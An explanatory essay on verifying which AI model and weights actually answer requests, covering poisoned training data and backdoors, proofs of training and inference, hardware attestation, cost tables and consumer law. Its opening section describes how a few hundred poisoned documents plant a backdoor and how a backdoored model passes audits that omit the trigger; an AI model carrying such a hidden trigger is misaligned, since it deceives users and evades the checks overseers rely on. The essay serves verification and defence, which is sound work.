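Training data and training code are the closest thing a model has to source code, but developers who publish weights usually keep both secret. If they published them, researchers could look for poisoned documents directly, though the search would be long. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, out of roughly 155 million if the others were about as long. Open data would be most useful together with a scanner that finds suspicious phrases, because a researcher could search the data for such a phrase in minutes and see what the surrounding text trained the model to do.

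Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that data and nothing else. To prove it, somebody would have to repeat the training and get the same weights. Souly and colleagues could reproduce parts of the training of Pythia, a family of open models, because its developers had published the code, intermediate versions and the state of the training software. Repeating a whole run costs about as much as the original, and rounding differences between chips can produce different weights unless the software controls the rounding.

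A matching result would rule out secret edits to the weights but not poison in the published data, because everyone who trained on that data would get the same backdoor. The same thing happens when everyone builds a program with the same compromised compiler.

The random numbers used in training need checking too. In the 2022 result on networks with one hidden layer, the malicious company runs the promised training program on the promised data and tampers only with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, the company could prove it drew them fairly, or several independent servers could generate them together.

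A cryptographic proof of training would let others check a training run without repeating it, and could keep the data secret. Producing such proofs is still far too slow for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. If the data were secret, users also couldn't check it for poison themselves, so they would need someone they trust to inspect it.

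zkLLMPoT stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models", but it avoids this overhead by proving how well the model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer first commits to the finished weights. An auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them or how it scores on another agreed measure. Because the developer commits before seeing the texts, it can't adjust the model to suit them.

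Liang and colleagues estimate that, for texts of 512 tokens, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds to generate for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They added up measurements of the main operations on artificial data to get these times, so a complete proof of a real model may take longer.

Such a proof could show that a secret model refuses harmful requests that its developer had never seen. Liang and colleagues warn that it would not guarantee safety more broadly or show where the weights came from. A backdoored model would still pass if the test texts left out the trigger. But if a scanner or an incident had already pointed to a suspicious phrase, the auditor could include it in the texts and learn how the committed model responds without seeing the weights.

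## Which check suits which user, and at what cost?

A company that buys answers through a relay should start with a black-box test, which costs a few cents and requires no one's permission. Attestation suits customers who want a check on every answer and trust whoever has physical access to the machines. Proofs of inference offer the strongest guarantee, but they exist only as prototypes and cost too much for most everyday answers. A person with a chat app can run almost none of these checks and has to rely on the app's maker.

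### Who could still cheat

The table shows which substitutions each method would detect, depending on who carries them out or helps. In the table, a dishonest developer is one that serves weights other than those it published or committed to, and a dishonest chip maker is one that helps somebody forge an attestation.

| Method | Relay | Provider | Intruder | Developer | Chip maker | Who must cooperate | Closed weights? | In use today? |
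|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box test | Complete swaps | Complete swaps | If tested in time | Later changes only | Complete swaps | Nobody | Yes, with a trusted reference | Yes, mostly by researchers |
| Running the model yourself | Yes | Yes | If the file is signed | No | Yes | Developer, by publishing the weights | No | Yes |
| Re-running random answers | Yes | If it cheats regularly | If many answers change | With an outside auditor | Yes | Provider, for seeds or activations | If the auditor has the weights | Rarely |
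| Attestation with a weight hash | Yes | Unless it tampers with the machine | Usually | Unless it tampers with the machine | No | Provider and chip makers | Yes, with a commitment | Yes, at a few services |
| Proof of inference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a commitment | Yes | Provider | Yes | Prototypes only |

None of these methods detects a backdoor in the promised weights.

Black-box tests and attestation work well together because each can catch what the other misses. A test of the model's answers can still catch a provider that forges an attestation by tampering with its hardware. If a provider quantizes its weights slightly, it may pass that test, but the weight hash in an honest attestation will reveal that the weights have changed.

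### Checking a dollar's worth of answers

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, FlashProve's figures imply that a proof costs about 0.8 cents. A proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary run, so a run costs about a hundredth of a cent, and 10,000 short answers cost the provider roughly one dollar in GPU time.

| Check | Extra cost | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every answer | $72–94 | Near-certainty about each answer |
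| Proof of a random 1% | 72–94 cents | A 63% chance of catching a provider that substitutes 1% of answers, and near-certainty if it substitutes 10% |
| Attestation on one H100 | 4–9 cents | A check that covers every answer, if nobody has tampered with the machine |
| Re-running a random 1% | About 1 cent | The same odds as proving 1%, if each check is reliable and the user trusts the auditor |
| Black-box test with 250 requests | 0.3–4.8 cents, plus 6–96 cents for the reference | The right decision about a complete swap over 99.5% of the time |

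The attestation figure is based on the 4% to 8% throughput loss that Chrapek and colleagues measured. The cost depends heavily on the software. On a newer B200 chip with an unpatched serving program, the measured loss was 34% to 39%, which would add 52 to 64 cents.

The black-box test costs the same however many answers the company buys, so it gets relatively cheaper as traffic grows.

The table doesn't include all the time, data and money these checks require. To check 100 FlashProve proofs, a customer has to download 1.9 gigabytes and run one processor thread for 35 minutes. The provider also spends about $2 of GPU time committing to the weights, once per model. Re-running is cheap only for an auditor who already has a suitable machine. Renting eight H100s for an hour would cost $24, even if the checks took only a few seconds.

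The weaker proofs that reveal random parts of a computation would add almost nothing to the provider's GPU bill. For Llama 2 7B, Anchuri and colleagues needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a whole run, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. But their proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

### How close are these methods to everyday use?

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models while they run. The paper appeared on 10 September and relies mainly on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May. Fifteen of the 20 already had commercial technology behind them, but the three closest to verifying a model's identity did not.

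Ansari rates attestation as "near-term", meaning the technology exists and providers could build it into their products within two or three years. He blames the delay on product decisions. He rates proofs of inference as "require R&D", which he puts at five to ten years, and gives the same rating to hardware-signed certificates that tie each answer to its input and weights. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 methods and agreed with Ansari on five, so a one-step difference on this scale shouldn't carry much weight.

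The rating for proofs already looks too pessimistic. Ansari wrote that researchers had demonstrated proofs only on small models and that their cost was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. Less than two months later, FlashProve produced proofs for a model with 400 billion weights. Its overhead is still close to two orders of magnitude, so proving every answer remains too expensive, as Ansari wrote, but a customer could afford to have a sample of answers proved.

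Constantin reports that Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and each of the newest systems has an important limitation. FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens. Solberg's Sable handles 16,384 but could leak secret weights. Song's design works with the model exactly as the provider serves it, but one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that this version keeps the weights secret is unfinished. By Ansari's definitions, proofs of short answers now seem near-term, while proofs of long conversations with a closed model still need research.

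Ansari also rates how well each method holds up against 12 combinations of adversary and capability. Attestation is adequate in two, partly adequate in six and inadequate in one, and does not apply to the other three. Proofs are inadequate in three and don't apply to the other nine. The ratings for proofs presumably reflect how immature the method was rather than any weakness in its guarantee.

Smaller companies may be ahead of the four that Ansari studied. *Verifiable AI Inference*, by the GitHub user dcolley (2026), describes a system from the company Tinfoil that hashes a model's files and includes the hash in the attestation. Each response can carry a receipt that links the two, which is close to the certificate that Ansari considers years away.

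### A person with a chat app

Someone who uses a developer's own chat app has no independent way to check which weights produce the answers. Typing in test questions is unreliable because the app adds its own instructions and tools.

Users can avoid unnecessary intermediaries. A developer's own app doesn't send requests through a relay, while an unfamiliar app that offers an expensive model at a steep discount may use several. If a small open model is good enough, users can download a signed copy and run it on their own computers.

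A few services run the check for their users. WhatsApp's software verifies an attestation before it sends a request to Meta's protected servers. Tinfoil's software compares the attested weights with a published commitment for the model the user requested. In both cases, the user still has to trust the app to do this honestly.

FlashProve's proofs are too large and too slow to check on a phone after every message, but an app could check one occasionally, perhaps overnight.

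People who can't run any checks still benefit from other customers' audits, unless somebody has singled them out. A journalist or official who fears this should run a model on their own machine for anything sensitive.

### A company that pays for an API

A company can do more without help. In its settings, it can request a pinned version, specify the precision and turn off automatic routing. According to yam News, OpenRouter allows quantized copies, which run at lower precision, unless the customer opts out. The same report describes a router from Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which chooses a model for each query and reportedly saved early testers 30% to 50%. Companies that use such a router should not attribute the results to a single model.

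Running the 250-request test every day would cost at most about $18 a year, plus the cost of a new reference whenever the developer updates the model. The company should add requests that reflect its own needs and keep the replies. If a test fails, old replies can help show when the change began.

With an open model, the company can re-run some answers or hire somebody to do so. Any stronger check depends on the provider. In the documents Ansari examined, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI described an attested service for its models. Google and Amazon rented out protected machines but did not offer attestation through their model APIs. A customer who wants attestation today will probably have to use a specialised host or run an open model on a rented protected machine.

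Switching to an attested service may require little programming. dcolley notes that these services often accept requests in OpenAI's format, and the client software checks the attestation before it sends the first request. Proofs require a bigger change because they arrive after the answer, so the company has to decide whether its software should wait for the proof and what to do if it never comes.

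### A regulator or outside evaluator

An evaluator has to know that its results apply to the model the public gets. Several vendors offer tools for reporting test results, but Ansari found none that cryptographically signs the results, so readers rely on the developer's honesty. For now, an evaluator can ask the developer for a pinned version and repeat some of its tests through an ordinary customer account after the release. A large difference in refusals would justify asking the developer for an explanation.

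Proofs would let the evaluator check much more. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current methods make it feasible to prove which version of a model is running, and doing so would be commercially useful. At FlashProve's speed, proofs of 300 short answers would cost about $2.30 and have about a 95% chance of catching a developer that uses a different model for 1% of its answers. The developer would have to agree to the proofs, and a government could make that a condition of approval.

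Regulators can also demand records, inspect machines and punish a provider that refuses to prove an answer. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, and Constantin reports that regulators could use them to check that a provider's chips serve approved models. But each proof covers only one answer, so a provider could prove every public answer while running an unapproved model for its own staff on other chips. The regulator would also need to know how many chips the provider has and what the ones that produce no proofs are doing.

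Verification is hardest when governments check each other. Ansari considers none of his 20 methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

### Should hardware come first?

Chrapek and colleagues call TEEs the only practical way to protect language models in use. They compare TEEs with methods such as watermarks, which help detect theft after it happens, and with computing on encrypted data, which can be up to 10,000 times slower. However, they mainly want to keep prompts and weights secret. A proof of inference has a different purpose, so their comparison doesn't settle whether it would identify a model better than a TEE would. noze argues more narrowly that customers can get hardware attestation now if they accept the chip maker's stated limits. For the H100, the chip maker doesn't claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks.

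Song objects that attestation moves the user's trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware. He adds that it works only on particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. He rejects signed receipts from the provider because they come from the party under suspicion, and he rejects re-running the model because customers of closed models don't have the weights. The forged attestations of the past 15 months support his first objection, but customers who wait for his alternative will have no check in the meantime.

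The largest providers mostly rely on contracts and audits. Ansari lists security certifications that Anthropic publishes, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These cover a company's controls and procedures and can help a customer judge whether an employee could easily swap a model, but they don't show which weights produced an answer. Contracts and audits may be enough for a company with a large, well-known supplier that would lose more from a scandal than it could save on chips. They offer little protection against a small relay that can close and reopen under another name.

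Attestation seems the best next step for most customers because it already works, adds modest overhead and covers every answer. Proofs should come first when the data centre's owner is under suspicion, as in safety evaluations of closed models.

### Why would a provider agree?

*AViD Workshop 2026* points out that developers also have a reason to adopt verifiable inference, because it protects them against insiders and tampering. Honest hosts of open models could also use attestation to justify charging more than a rival that secretly quantizes its models.

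The same checks take away freedom that providers value. A provider that has committed to one set of weights can't quietly move customers to a cheaper model when its servers are full, and it has to announce every update. As long as customers keep buying without asking for evidence, a provider gains little by being the first to offer it. A few large buyers or a government could change this by making attestation a condition of purchase.

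### Consumer law and contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A company that sells one model under another's name makes a false claim about its product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, which helps because tests on answers can rarely establish intent. According to yam News, the ban may also cover a company that substitutes models by default and discloses this only deep in its documentation.

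In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that companies which "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states would risk deceiving consumers. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes the problem as undisclosed modifications. The proposal targets state AI laws, but the same reasoning would apply to secretly replacing the promised model with another.

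The FTC's proposal has met strong opposition. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 plan to restrict television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress curbed the agency's powers. These objections hardly affect a case about a false model name, because the FTC would have to establish which model answered but not whether the answers were true.

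Safety claims could also create liability. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argues that an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies could turn their voluntary safety statements into evidence. In such a case, it would look bad for a company if its system card described different weights from the ones its customers received.

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with very large amounts of computing power. Ansari notes that this threshold doesn't address inference, so it gives users no right to evidence of which model answered. Ordinary consumer law may help more. A 2019 EU directive requires digital services to match the description in the consumer's contract, and an older one bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. Neither was written with model names in mind, but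 both would presumably cover an app that advertises one model and uses another. National consumer authorities and courts enforce these rules.

Businesses have to rely more on their contracts. yam News reports that lawyers usually regard AI models as services, so warranties written for goods fit them poorly. dcolley adds that API contracts typically don't tie the model on the bill to the weights that ran. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for clauses that:

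- identify the model by version, precision and, where possible, a hash or commitment;
- require notice before the provider changes the weights, system prompt or filters;
- let the customer choose random answers for the provider to prove or an auditor to re-run, and treat a refusal as a failed check;
- set a refund or penalty for undisclosed substitution.

The less likely the checks are to catch a cheating host, the larger the penalty has to be. If a month of checks has a 63% chance of catching the host, a penalty of twice its monthly savings is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance is only 5%, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the savings.

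Small customers will rarely get such terms, and few people would sue over a chatbot subscription. Public authorities can act for many customers at once, but only if they can find the company, which may be impossible with a shadow API.
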